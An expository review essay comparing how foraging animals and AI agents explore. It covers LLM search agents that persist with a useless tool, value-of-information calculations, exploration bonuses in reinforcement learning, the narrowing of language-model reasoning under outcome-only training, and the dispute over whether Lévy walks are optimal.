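Another experiment separates a model's judgment of a source from its decision to leave it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven language-model agents questions to answer with a search tool, and sometimes made the tool return irrelevant paragraphs. Each agent had eight actions, including its final answer. The researchers recorded whether the agent judged each result useful.

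The agents whose judgments were recorded called the broken tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7 percent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the researchers made it answer, it was right on 114.

The original instructions omitted the limit on actions and the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so some persistence was reasonable. Adding this information made the smaller models answer, but mostly on the last allowed action. When the researchers doubled the limit to 16 actions, those models moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and their accuracy on a failing source did not improve.

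In the version most like patch foraging, the agents also had a slower backup tool that worked. Two Qwen3 models switched to it after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17 percent of questions by its fourth action. Of the agents tested, only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on accumulated evidence without being prompted. A search agent trained with reinforcement learning largely failed to do this.

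When Zhang and colleagues' software forced an agent to answer after five useless results in a row, success with a failing tool rose for every model. The agents' own judgments were therefore good enough to support a better stopping rule. Discounting poorly explains why they didn't follow one, because it makes an agent linger at a source that still yields rewards, and the failing tool was returning nothing useful.

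## Searching in order to learn: sampling in animals and exploration bonuses in agents

The agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiment kept using a search tool they had already judged useless. A forager can also make the opposite mistake and never try a source that is better than the one it has. The classic foraging models leave this mistake out because their foragers know every source in advance. When a forager lacks that knowledge, visiting an unfamiliar source can provide information as well as food, and biologists can calculate the value of that information.

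### What a try is worth

The value of information is the extra reward a forager can expect from choosing better after learning something. Information that couldn't change any choice has no value in this sense.

Suppose a bird knows a bush that gives it 5 berries on every visit. It has never tried a second bush, which gives either 8 or 2 berries on every visit. The bird has learned from similar bushes that one in four gives 8. The second bush therefore gives 3.5 berries on average, and a bird with only one visit left should ignore it.

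A bird with more time can try the new bush once and go back to the old one if it is disappointed. The try costs 1.5 berries on average. Afterward the bird gets 8 berries a visit with probability one quarter and 5 otherwise, which averages 5.75, or 0.75 more than if it had never tried. With n visits left, the try pays when

0.75 × (n − 1) > 1.5

so the bird needs more than three visits. With 20 visits left, it can expect 112.75 berries if it tries the new bush first and 100 if it never does. If it waits until 10 visits remain, the try gains it only 5.25 berries instead of 12.75, so it should explore early.

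If the bird already knew that the second bush gave exactly 3.5 berries, it would learn nothing from a visit and should never go. In the original example, it should stop exploring after one visit, because it then has nothing left to learn. Discounting reduces the value of exploring, much as a shortage of time does. If the bird had unlimited visits but gave each one γ times the weight of the one before, trying the second bush would be worthwhile only if γ were above two-thirds.

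The same pattern holds in more complicated problems. *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks* (Averbeck, 2015) analyzed bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown odds. More uncertainty or a longer time horizon raised the value of actions that pay off later relative to actions that pay off immediately. A forager should therefore explore more when it has more time left, and less as learning reduces its uncertainty.

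Rare rewards make information slow to collect, so a forager needs more time to benefit from exploring. Suppose the good kind of bush gives 800 berries on one visit in a hundred and nothing on the others, while the bad kind never gives any. The good kind still averages 8 berries a visit, but the bird now learns very little from an empty visit. The probability that the bush is good falls from 25 percent to 24.8 percent after one empty visit, and is still about 11 percent after a hundred.

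But a forager with no good alternative gives up little by exploring. In the task of 20 choices between left and right, an agent that has found nothing loses no reward by trying another sequence, so it only has to decide which one to try. If it never repeats a failed sequence, it will need about 524,000 tries on average, compared with about a million if it chooses at random. Rare reward is therefore a good reason to explore when the known options are nearly worthless and plenty of time remains, but a much weaker reason when the agent already has a steady source of reward.

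### Do animals sample this way?

Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor (1978) gave great tits a choice between two unfamiliar feeding sites. The birds first sampled both sites and then fed almost exclusively at the better one, according to *Contrafreeloading in Starlings* (Bean, Mason and Bateson, 1999).

Kacelnik (1979), in *Studies of foraging behaviour and time budgeting in Great Tits (Parus major)*, tested how well the birds balanced sampling and feeding when each site rewarded them after an unpredictable number of attempts. He used a program to calculate the best balance for a session of limited length, and the birds came close to it. Their behavior fitted maximizing the total food from a session better than maximizing the chance of food on the next attempt. This supports the value-of-information account, since a bird that cared only about its next attempt would never accept a worse chance of food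 now in order to learn.

Bumblebees also sample, but they continue after forming a preference. In *Bees in two-armed bandit situations*, Keasar, Rashkovich and colleagues (2002) let each of 72 bees make 300 visits to blue and yellow artificial flowers that refilled with different probabilities. Theory predicts more sampling when the two sources are similar, because it takes more visits to tell them apart. Consistent with this, the bees specialized more when the probabilities differed more. Their preferences usually settled by about the 200th visit, but they still visited the poorer color unless it never contained food.

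This persistence reduces how much nectar a bee collects if nothing changes. When the two kinds of flower give nectar on 80 and 20 percent of visits, a bee that makes a fifth of its visits to the poorer kind gets 15 percent less than one that makes none. Visiting the poorer kind may still be sensible outdoors, where a poor flower species can become a good one. But Keasar and colleagues also reproduced the main results with a simple learning rule, in which the simulated bee chose each color in proportion to how strongly it associated that color with food. A bee could therefore appear to balance learning against feeding without representing its own uncertainty.

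Starlings provide more direct evidence that animals look for information. Bean and colleagues gave eight birds a dish of freely available turkey crumbs and a second dish of crumbs mixed with sand. The birds ate more from the free dish when a transparent cover let them see into the second dish, but more from the second dish when the cover was opaque. In another experiment, the researchers removed the best of four dishes, and the birds reliably went to the second best. But birds that had spent less effort on the poorer dishes did no worse in this test, so the birds may have learned nothing useful from some of their digging.

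Starlings that had gone without food for longer ate less from the dishes that required work. This fits poorly with the idea that scarcity makes animals curious, although it makes sense if a hungry bird has to eat now and can't wait for information to become useful. Gerbils did less of this sampling when food sources changed unpredictably between sessions, but Bean and colleagues point out that the information account could have explained the opposite result too.

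People respond to the time left in much the way the theory predicts. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* describes a game with two slot machines with unknown average payouts. After four fixed choices, the player gets either one free choice or six. Researchers measure exploration by how much behavior changes between the short and long games. Impatience correlated with deliberate information-seeking but not with random variation in choices. *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* used a different game and found that people chose the best-looking option less often, and new or apparently poor options more often, when more choices remained.

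### What a patch can teach

A forager has to estimate how good a patch is from what it has found there. Bayesian models describe the best way to do this: the forager starts with the known mix of rich and poor patches, then updates its estimate with each find and each empty interval. Valone (2024), in *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like estimation in animals*, reports that patch use in nine species of birds and mammals matched such models. The review collected supporting evidence and was not designed as a test, so it doesn't establish how common the ability is.

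These models usually assume that the forager knows the mix of patches. In *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging*, Kilpatrick and El Hady (2026) analyzed a forager that must learn the mix too. In their model, food turns up at random times, and each item eaten lowers the arrival rate by a fixed amount.

As a forager depletes a patch, it finds food more slowly, but it also learns how rich the patch was. Take two patches with starting rates of 1 and 2 items a minute, and suppose each item eaten lowers the rate by 0.1. At first, the average wait is 1 minute in the poorer patch and half a minute in the richer one. After five items, the wait is 2 minutes in the poorer patch and 40 seconds in the richer one, so the ratio between them has grown from two to three. After nine items the ratio is eleven, so the patches become easier to tell apart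 as the forager eats.

Kilpatrick and El Hady calculated that a forager in an environment of identical patches would learn a starting rate of 2 almost three times as fast with depletion as without it. At a starting rate of about 0.5, depletion gave no advantage because the forager lost too much time replacing exhausted patches. Even without depletion, the time needed to estimate a rate to a given relative accuracy is inversely proportional to the rate, so food that turns up a tenth as often takes ten times as long to learn about.

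Depleting a patch doesn't help the forager learn what fraction of patches are rich, which takes visits to many patches. If 40 percent of patches are rich, a forager that has correctly classified 10 patches still has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and it would need to classify about 96 to reduce the error to 5 points. The forager should therefore leave even rich patches early to learn the mix, but stay in them to get food. This conflict is sharpest when the forager is new to the environment.

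If a fixed set of patches refills, a forager maximizes reward by settling into a circuit of the rich ones. When the patches refill quickly, it learns a few of them very well and remains ignorant of the rest, so the best policy for foraging explores poorly. Kilpatrick and El Hady also found that a forager that modeled its environment earned more reward than one that learned a rule from reward alone, provided its assumptions about depletion were roughly right.

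### Rewarding a program for novelty

As Scholey and colleagues point out, foraging researchers use "exploration" to mean leaving a patch to look at others, whether or not chance plays any part in the decision. In reinforcement learning, the word often refers to how loosely an agent's choices follow its estimates of value. Mehlhorn, Newell and colleagues (2015), in *Unpacking the Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoff*, give the example of the epsilon-greedy rule, under which an agent usually takes the action it estimates to be best but occasionally acts at random.

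Random actions explore badly when the reward is many steps away, because they tend to cancel out. A simulated animal that moves its joints at random mostly twitches. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* uses a network trained on recordings of real rats to generate whole behaviors at random instead of single movements. The virtual rat covered more ground this way than when it sampled from a network suited to fine control. An agent can also cover ground by making a few of its random moves very long.

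Exploration bonuses instead teach the agent to seek out unfamiliar situations before it has found any of the real reward. The simplest bonus depends on a count. If the agent has been in a situation N times, it gets

bonus = β / √N

where β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Statistical uncertainty about an average shrinks at the same rate, so the bonus falls roughly as the agent learns. It doesn't depend directly on how much time is left, which matters so much to a forager.

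Counting fails when the agent sees images, because it almost never sees exactly the same image twice. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) estimated counts with a model that assigns a probability to each image. If one more observation of an image raises its probability a lot, the image must have been unfamiliar, and the agent gets a large bonus.

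They tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game in which an explorer moves through an underground temple. To earn the first points, the player must climb down ladders, jump to a rope, avoid a rolling skull and reach a key. In 2015, the learning program DQN had scored zero on the game, while a professional human tester scored 4,367. After 50 million frames of play, DQN had seen two of the 24 rooms on the first level without the bonus and 15 with it.

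Novelty was a useful guide in this game because the agent had to go through new rooms to get more points. Novelty would be nearly useless in the 20-choice task if a correct choice looked the same as a wrong one. A bonus would keep the agent from repeating sequences, which would only halve the search. Bonuses help with rare rewards when reaching new places also tends to bring the agent closer to a reward.

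### Curiosity and the noisy television

Another kind of bonus rewards surprise. The agent trains a network to predict what it will see next and earns a reward equal to the prediction error. As a place becomes familiar, the predictions become accurate and the bonus disappears, so the agent moves on.

A bonus for prediction error works only if the error shrinks with experience. Suppose a room contains a machine that flips a fair coin and shows 0 or 1. The best prediction is always 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 however long the agent watches. Once the agent has learned to predict everything else, the coin offers the largest bonus in the environment. Yet its value of information is zero, because no flip helps predict the next one or improves any choice. Prediction error is therefore a poor proxy for information where events are random.

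In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) tried to avoid this trap by having the agent predict only features that help identify its own actions, so that leaves blowing in the wind would earn it no bonus. But an agent can also control a source of noise. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent a button that switched it to a random channel. The television drastically slowed the agent's progress toward the maze's real reward, although some agents eventually learned to collect it.

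One remedy, which Schmidhuber suggested in 1991, is to reward an agent for improving its predictions instead of for prediction errors. The agent then gets no reward for watching coin flips, since its predictions never improve. Kilpatrick and El Hady apply a similar principle to their information-seeking forager, measuring its success by how fast its uncertainty falls.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, also published by Burda, Edwards and colleagues in 2018, removes chance from what the agent has to predict. One network, with random settings that never change, turns each image into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the images the agent has seen. Its error is large on unfamiliar images and falls on familiar ones. Because the agent no longer has to predict the future, an event's randomness alone does not make the error large, though images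 that never repeat can still look new.

The method averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge and was the first to beat average human play there without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. It occasionally finished the first level.

### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore improved on these scores by keeping a record of where the agent had been. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), who developed it, argued that agents trained with bonuses often lose track of promising places. For example, an agent might use up the bonus near the start of two corridors, go down one, and forget how to reach the unexplored part of the other. Even if it remembers, the random actions that help it explore may kill it on the way back.

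Go-Explore works as follows:

1. It shrinks each game image to a few coarse pixels and treats images that then look alike as one place.
2. It stores every place it has reached, with the best route found so far.
3. It picks a stored place, favoring those that look promising, and returns there without exploring on the way.
4. It acts at random from that point and stores any new places or better routes.
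5. When it has found a high-scoring route, it trains a policy to reproduce the route reliably, even when the game adds random disturbances.

The resulting policies averaged more than 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best result. With some human knowledge about the game built in, they averaged more than 650,000. The comparison with earlier agents isn't entirely fair, because Go-Explore returned to places by restoring a saved state of the game, which a robot can't do. In *First return, then explore* (2021), the same group also trained a policy that could travel back to a chosen place without restoring the game.

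Later work combined or replaced the hand-designed parts. Agent57 (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) learned a range of policies from cautious to highly exploratory and adjusted how often it used each. It was the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari collection. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) used a language model to choose which stored places to return to, so designers no longer had to write rules for identifying promising ones.

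### Language models rewarded only for the answer

Many companies now train language models by comparing several answers to each problem and rewarding only the final result. Training then makes every step in the better answers more likely and every step in the worse ones less likely. There is usually no bonus for novelty, so the model explores only because it chooses its words partly at random, which makes its answers differ.

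This process can easily narrow the range of methods a model uses, because the reward doesn't depend on how many correct methods the model can use. Suppose a model uses one correct method 5 percent of the time. In a group of four answers, there is an 81 percent chance that none uses that method. If another method succeeds, training makes it more likely, and the rare method becomes less likely because the probabilities must add up to one.

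Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models before and after such training many attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. With enough attempts, the original models could already solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could.

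An invented example shows how both results can be true. Before training, a model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. Afterward, it always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. Its score with one attempt per problem rises from 5 to 60 percent, but its score with 100 attempts per problem falls from about 99 to 60 percent.

Lucky guesses complicate the measurement. Answers in one popular mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,000 times would have a 63 percent chance of finding any given answer. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to hard problems and found correct reasoning in most cases, and they saw the same crossover in programming, where guessing rarely works. But Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct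 Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on recent competition problems however many attempts each model had. They used another language model to check the reasoning, so their result depends on how reliable its judgments were.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied the narrowing as it happened. Entropy measures how spread out a model's choices are, and is zero if it always picks the same next word. Without countermeasures, entropy fell sharply early in training, and most of the improvement in performance came in the same period. The two followed a simple relationship:

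R = −a × exp(H) + b

Here R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. The model in effect gains accuracy by losing variety, so performance can't rise above b − a, its value when entropy reaches zero. A small share of words caused most of the fall in entropy, and limiting updates for those words kept entropy higher and improved the final results.

Longer and more varied training can have the opposite effect. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using several measures to keep entropy from collapsing. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original could not solve no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains were largest where the original was weakest, but the range of problems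 the model could solve narrowed on some of the mathematics that the original already handled well.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of how a model can learn something new from outcomes alone. The researchers first taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in succession. The model could then apply longer combinations unseen in training. Training on single operations did not produce this ability. A model that already has the individual skills can therefore find new combinations by trial and error, if short ones succeed often enough to be rewarded.

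Clay and colleagues' 2026 experiment with a film quotation points to the same dependence on early success. Outcome-only training strengthens what the model happens to try. It tends to narrow the range of methods the model uses on problems where one method already works, but it can widen that range when the tasks are varied, some attempts succeed, and the designers preserve variety, for example by rewarding the best of several attempts.

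An agent's entropy can also fall without the agent losing its ability to explore. An agent that works through the 20-choice task in numerical order has no randomness, yet it searches better than one that chooses at random. Yue and colleagues measured how many different solutions a model can produce when it starts afresh each time. Measuring a forager's exploration, in which each result guides the next choice, requires a different test.

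### Curious training and curious agents

Training with an exploration bonus doesn't necessarily produce a curious agent. Go-Explore explores during training by storing a list of places it has reached and extending the list with random actions, but its final policy follows a known route. A count-based bonus also fades as the agent learns its surroundings, so a policy trained until the bonus is negligible may have no reason left to explore. It might keep some exploratory habits, but the bonus alone doesn't ensure they would be useful elsewhere.

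Training an agent on many unfamiliar tasks can teach it to explore without any bonus. For example, an agent could be trained on thousands of pairs of bushes like those in the earlier example, each time having to find out whether the new bush is good. If it gets 20 visits to each pair, a policy that tries the new bush first earns 12.75 percent more than one that never does, so ordinary reward favors trying it. If it gets only two visits, trying the new bush earns 9.25 berries on average and ignoring it earns 10, so the same training produces an agent that doesn't explore.

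Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) showed that this works in *RL²*. They trained a network with memory on many randomly generated tasks and let it keep that memory between attempts at the same task. On small bandit problems, it performed nearly as well as algorithms that mathematicians had designed for them. In mazes, it usually found the target much faster on its second attempt, though it sometimes forgot where the target was. Rentschler and Roberts's results, which depended on repeated games and a long enough memory, fit the same explanation.

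Language models can acquire such habits too. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on its own more successful attempts at ten groups of tasks that require gathering information, including guessing games and bandit problems. The model also improved on groups of tasks left out of its training.

Learned exploration still reflects the tasks that produced it. An agent trained where one in four new bushes is good learns that unfamiliar sources are worth trying, and may keep trying them where none are good. Sparse rewards alone do not teach this habit and can prevent it, because an agent that never finds a good bush during training is never rewarded for exploring.

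## Lévy walks and the search for rare targets

A forager that doesn't know where food is can't choose the best direction, but it still has to decide how far to go before it turns. It will search the same ground repeatedly if it turns too often, and leave behind whatever it has just found if it never turns. In 1999, a group of physicists argued that one mixture of short and long moves finds rare targets fastest. If they were right, rare rewards would favor bold exploration even in a forager that learns nothing as it searches. Later mathematical work showed that their result holds only under much narrower conditions, though a different argument supports the same mixture when the size of the target is unknown.

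### What the walk looks like

A Lévy walk is a random walk at constant speed in which the walker repeatedly picks a random direction and goes straight for a random distance l. The probability of a step of length l is proportional to l^−μ, so long steps are rare, but much more common than under a bell curve. Because the speed is constant, longer steps take more time, whereas in a Lévy flight the walker jumps any distance instantly (Zaburdaev, Denisov and Klafter, 2014, *Lévy walks*).

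The exponent μ usually lies between 1 and 3. The table compares three walks whose steps range from 1 to 1,000 units.

| μ | Average step | Steps longer than 10 | Steps longer than 100 | Distance covered in steps longer than 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 111 | 59% | 26% | 88% |
| 2 | 6.9 | 10% | 0.9% | 33% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.9% |

The walker travels mostly in long straight lines when μ is near 1 and jitters like a speck of dust in water (Brownian motion) when μ is near 3. At μ = 2, the inverse-square or Cauchy walk, steps of 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 units each account for a third of the distance, so the walker divides its time equally among searching nearby, moving a moderate distance and traveling far away.

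### The 1999 argument

Viswanathan, Buldyrev and colleagues proposed the inverse-square walk as an optimal search in *Optimizing the success of random searches* (1999). *Lévy walkers inside spherical shells with absorbing boundaries* (Caramês, Matos and colleagues, including Viswanathan, 2022) restates the model. In the model, a forager looks for randomly scattered targets. If it sees one within a fixed radius, it moves straight to the target. Otherwise it takes a step of the Lévy walk and keeps looking along the way. Its efficiency is the number of targets it finds per unit of time.

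The best exponent depends on what happens to a target after the forager finds it. If the target disappears permanently, the forager does best to travel in straight lines, with μ close to 1, because any turn could take it back over ground it has already emptied.

If the target becomes available again, the forager starts each new search right beside it and far from all the others. Long steps usually carry the forager away before it finds that target again. Short steps usually bring it back quickly, but when they don't, it wanders through empty space for a very long time. The inverse-square walk is a compromise between these two sources of delay.

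The compromise works best on a line. Suppose a forager has one target 1 unit away on one side and another 10,000 units away on the other. If it picks a direction at random and walks straight, it is equally likely to travel 1 unit or 10,000, so the average search is about 5,000 units long. Moving the distant target 100 times farther away makes the average search about 100 times longer. The same is true of a forager that takes only short steps, because its rare long excursions dominate the average. But the inverse-square walker's average search grows roughly with the square root of the distance, so it becomes only about 10 times longer, apart from a slowly growing correction.

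On a line, the advantage of mixing short and long steps grows without limit as targets become rarer, as Buldyrev and colleagues proved in 2001. Animals mostly search in two or three dimensions, where simulations seemed to give the same answer but nobody had a proof.

### The dispute over two dimensions

In 2020, Levernier, Textor, Bénichou and Voituriez showed that the argument about rarity fails in two or more dimensions, where the rate at which a forager finds targets is proportional to their density for every exponent. If a Lévy walker with one exponent finds targets twice as fast as a walker with another when targets are fairly rare, it is still only about twice as fast when they are a thousand times rarer.

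A forager on a line is between two targets and can't leave that interval without crossing one of them. On a plane it can pass between targets, so it finds a new one only by searching new ground. The Lévy exponent affects how much new ground it covers in an hour, but the number of targets on that ground depends on their density.

The best exponent can still outperform the others by a fixed factor. Which exponent is best depends on three lengths, none of which measures how rare the targets are: how far away the forager can detect a target, how far from the last target it restarts, and the scale of its shortest steps.

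Several of the physicists behind the original result, including Buldyrev and Raposo, replied in *Comment on "Inverse Square Lévy Walks are not Optimal Search Strategies for d ≥ 2"* (2021). They accepted that the rate is proportional to density. They also agreed that exponents other than 2 can be best, which they said was already known. But they disputed that choosing the right exponent brings only a marginal gain. They simulated a plane with a million targets and found that the advantage of μ = 2 could be made arbitrarily large by restarting the forager close enough to the edge of the target it had just found.

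Levernier, Bénichou and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse square Lévy walks are not optimal search strategies for d≥2*, answered that this was a different limit. They had kept the restart distance and the step scale fixed while making targets rarer, and in that case the gain does stay bounded. They listed three conditions that must all hold for μ = 2 to be optimal:

1. The target reappears in the same place infinitely fast.
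2. The forager starts its next search infinitely close to the target's edge.
3. The scale of the forager's steps is infinitely smaller than the target.

To a forager that close to a large round target, the target's edge is effectively flat. Only the distance to the edge matters, so the problem becomes one-dimensional again and the earlier result holds. Levernier and colleagues knew of no experiment that had verified these conditions in a real system. They also pointed out that a forager free to choose its restart distance would start on the target and capture it again immediately.

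Caramês and colleagues then studied this limiting case in more detail. They replaced the plane full of targets with a ring. Its inner circle stands for the target just found, and its outer circle stands for all the others at their average distance. The walker starts just outside the inner circle and stops when it touches either one. Let δ be the gap between the walker and the inner circle, as a fraction of that circle's radius. When δ and the step scale are tiny and the outer circle is very far away, efficiency is proportional to

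δ^(−(μ − 1)/2) for μ below 2

δ^(−(3 − μ)/2) for μ above 2

Both expressions are largest at μ = 2. Ignoring constant factors, the inverse-square walk is about 10 times as efficient as straight lines or Brownian motion when the gap is 1 percent of the radius, and about 1,000 times as efficient when the gap is one millionth of the radius. In the simulations, the peak moved toward μ = 2 as the gap and the other quantities shrank.

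This calculation confirms the conditions in the reply more than it relaxes them. Caramês and colleagues solved a substitute problem and hope the result carries over to the original. They argue that revisits are common in nature because food can regrow, a forager can miss some of it, and a rich patch can reward several visits. That may be true, but a berry bush that refills overnight doesn't meet the condition that the target reappears at once, and a bird's flights are rarely much shorter than the bush is wide.

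The limit is also a poor model of searching for something new. Caramês and colleagues note that when the gap is tiny, the walker's efficiency depends almost entirely on the target it has just left. Most of the inverse-square walker's advantage therefore comes from finding the same target repeatedly. An agent that has never been rewarded has no such target to return to, so it is more like a forager whose targets disappear once found. In the model, that forager does best by moving in straight lines at any target density.

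That recommendation amounts to not searching the same place twice, which only halves the average search in the 20-choice task. It would also only halve it in a 200-choice task, even though the reward would be much rarer.

### Targets of unknown size

Guinard and Korman (2020), in *Intermittent Inverse-Square Lévy Walks are Optimal for Finding Targets of All Sizes*, support the inverse-square walk for a different reason. They studied intermittent search, in which a forager can detect a target only when it pauses between steps. This model suits animals that move in bursts and look around when they stop, since it is hard to scan carefully while moving fast.

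The forager starts at a random point in a square of area n, whose opposite edges connect so that it never meets a wall. It can detect a target within 1 unit of where it pauses. The square contains a single target with diameter D, the longest distance across it. No strategy can find this target in much less than n/D time on average, even if the forager has unlimited memory and knows the target's size. This limit follows from dividing the square into about n/D² regions, each somewhat larger than the target. The forager must check about half of them on average, and each move to a new region takes at least about D time. Multiplying the number of regions checked by the time per move gives n/D, apart from constant factors.

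Guinard and Korman proved that the inverse-square walk takes at most about n × (log n)³/D, whatever D is, without any adjustment to the size of the target. Every other exponent does badly somewhere:

- With μ below 2, the steps are so long that the forager makes few pauses and keeps flying over small targets. At μ = 1.5, its search for a small target exceeds the best possible time by a factor that grows at least as fast as n^(1/4).
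- With μ above 2, the forager takes too long to reach distant places, so it benefits too little when the target is large. At μ = 2.5, the factor grows at least as fast as √D.

The proof guarantees little at realistic sizes. For a square 300 units on a side, the cube of the natural logarithm of n is almost 1,500, which would far exceed the penalties for using the wrong exponent. The simulations are more convincing. In that square, the inverse-square walk found round targets in about 2n/(D + 1) units of time, or roughly 18,000 for a target 9 units across. The walk also needed only a rough estimate of the square's size, since overestimating the side by a factor of eight made the search at most 1.4 times as long.

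These results don't support the 1999 claim. The forager searches once for a single target, and the advantage of μ = 2 is that it works reasonably well for targets of any size. A forager that knew the size could do as well with another exponent. The benefit also depends on poor detection during movement. When Guinard and Korman let the forager detect targets perfectly while moving, walks with μ close to 1 were faster for every target size. When the forager had only a 10 percent chance of detecting targets per unit of time while moving, the results fell in between.

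In *Intermittent Cauchy walks enable optimal 3D search across target shapes and sizes*, Stromieri, Natale and Korman (2026) extended the proof to three dimensions, where the target's shape also matters. For convex targets, which have no dents, the best possible search time depends on surface area, and the inverse-square walk again comes within logarithmic factors of it. Walks with longer steps are slow to find small balls, and flat or elongated targets of any size. Walks with shorter steps are slow to find large balls and large discs, but they find long thin targets efficiently. A predator whose prey always has the same size and shape might therefore do well with a different exponent, while one that eats many kinds of prey should stay near 2.

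Training on sparse rewards loosely resembles this problem. A grader that scores only finished attempts gives the agent no credit for passing close to the answer, and designers may not know how many action sequences would earn the reward. But action sequences aren't points on a plane, and there may be no natural way to measure the distance between them, so the proofs don't apply directly to these agents.

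### Do animals search this way?

The first famous evidence came from wandering albatrosses. In 1996, Viswanathan and colleagues reported that the lengths of the birds' flights between landings on the sea followed a power law. Edwards, Phillips and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2007, using more information about where the birds had been, and found that the extremely long flights were spurious. The recorders on the birds' legs registered only wet or dry, so time spent sitting on the nest was counted as flight. Without those flights, the evidence for a Lévy pattern disappeared. Neither a new, more precise set of albatross recordings nor the earlier data on deer and bumblebees showed such a pattern.

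In 2012, Humphries, Weimerskirch and colleagues analyzed more recordings of albatross flights and reported that some paths did fit a Lévy pattern with an upper limit on step length, while others looked Brownian.

Sims, Southall and colleagues (2008) collected much more data for *Scaling laws of marine predator search behaviour*, using electronic tags to record 1,209,088 vertical movements by 31 animals from seven species. The movements of basking sharks, bigeye tuna, Atlantic cod, leatherback turtles and Magellanic penguins resembled Lévy walks, with an average exponent of 2.12, while those of catsharks and elephant seals did not. The average is close to the supposed optimum, but the individual exponents ranged from 1.34 to 2.91, most of the range possible for a Lévy walk.

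A path can also look like a Lévy walk because of where the food is. A monkey that knows every fruit tree in its forest can walk directly from one to the next. If the trees grow in groves, and the groves in larger clusters, the monkey will make many short trips and a few very long ones. Its steps will follow the spacing of the trees even though it isn't searching. Sims and colleagues discuss this explanation, and their own data make it hard to dismiss. They found that changes in the density of krill, which some of the predators eat, also followed a power law, with an exponent of 1.7.

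They nevertheless favor the view that the predators evolved or learned a good way to search. A shark can sense plankton only at short range, and plankton moves too much for the shark to find it again from memory, so a shark can't behave like the monkey. They also found that a basking shark less than a year old did not show the Lévy pattern, and they suggest it might acquire the pattern with experience, though one shark is very little evidence for that.

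In their simulations, a Lévy searcher found 14 percent more food when the prey was clustered in a Lévy pattern than when it was scattered at random. Among the clustered prey, a searcher that moved randomly found about 10 percent less food than the Lévy searcher. An advantage of that size could matter to natural selection, but it is far smaller than the unlimited advantage that made the original theory attractive.

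### What learning and evolution produce

Experiments with artificial foragers avoid some of these problems because researchers can see the rule the forager follows. Researchers can also let the forager learn its own step lengths instead of restricting it to Lévy walks.

In *Optimal foraging strategies can be learned*, Muñoz-Gil, López-Incera and colleagues (2023) trained agents to search for 100 targets in a square 100 units on a side. At each unit of distance, an agent chose whether to continue straight or turn in a random direction. Its only input was the distance it had travelled since it last turned or found a target. Each time it found a target, it received a reward of 1 and restarted a fixed distance away, and the target remained available.

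They compared the agents with the best Lévy walk and with the best two-scale walk, which mixes steps of two typical lengths. When an agent restarted 0.6 units from a target it could detect from 0.5 units, 96 percent of the steps in the best two-scale walk were about 1 unit long, and the rest were extremely long. A trained agent found 2 percent more targets than this walk, and the best Lévy walk found 15 percent fewer. In all but one of the environments tested, the best of ten trained agents beat both walks.

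The best Lévy walk in that setting had an exponent of about 1.64, which agrees with the outcome of the mathematical dispute. The targets reappeared at once, but the agent's smallest step was as long as the full width of its detection area, so the conditions that would make μ = 2 optimal did not hold.

The trained agents learned to use the restart distance. When they restarted 3 units from a target, for example, they were much more likely to turn after 3 units. An agent that had missed the target on its way back would be close to it at that point, so turning gave it another chance to find it. No Lévy walk can do this, because its step lengths follow a power law, which has no preferred length.

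Muñoz-Gil and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward equals the number of targets it finds per unit of time, so a policy that maximizes one also maximizes the other. This is weaker than their claim to have proved that learning converges to optimal search strategies, because an algorithm may still fail to find that policy. In their experiment, the agents' probability of turning after steps much longer than 100 units stayed at its starting value, because such steps were too rare to learn from.

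The designers also gave the agents a tendency to travel far. At the start of training, an agent had only a 1 percent chance of turning at each unit of distance. If that chance had been 50 percent, the probability of going straight for 20 units would have been about one in a million, the same as the probability of solving the 20-choice task by guessing. Agents that started that way gradually learned to take longer steps, but they took much longer to try them. The main result therefore shows that training can refine a mixture of step lengths, but it is weaker evidence that rare rewards can teach an agent that turns often to travel far.

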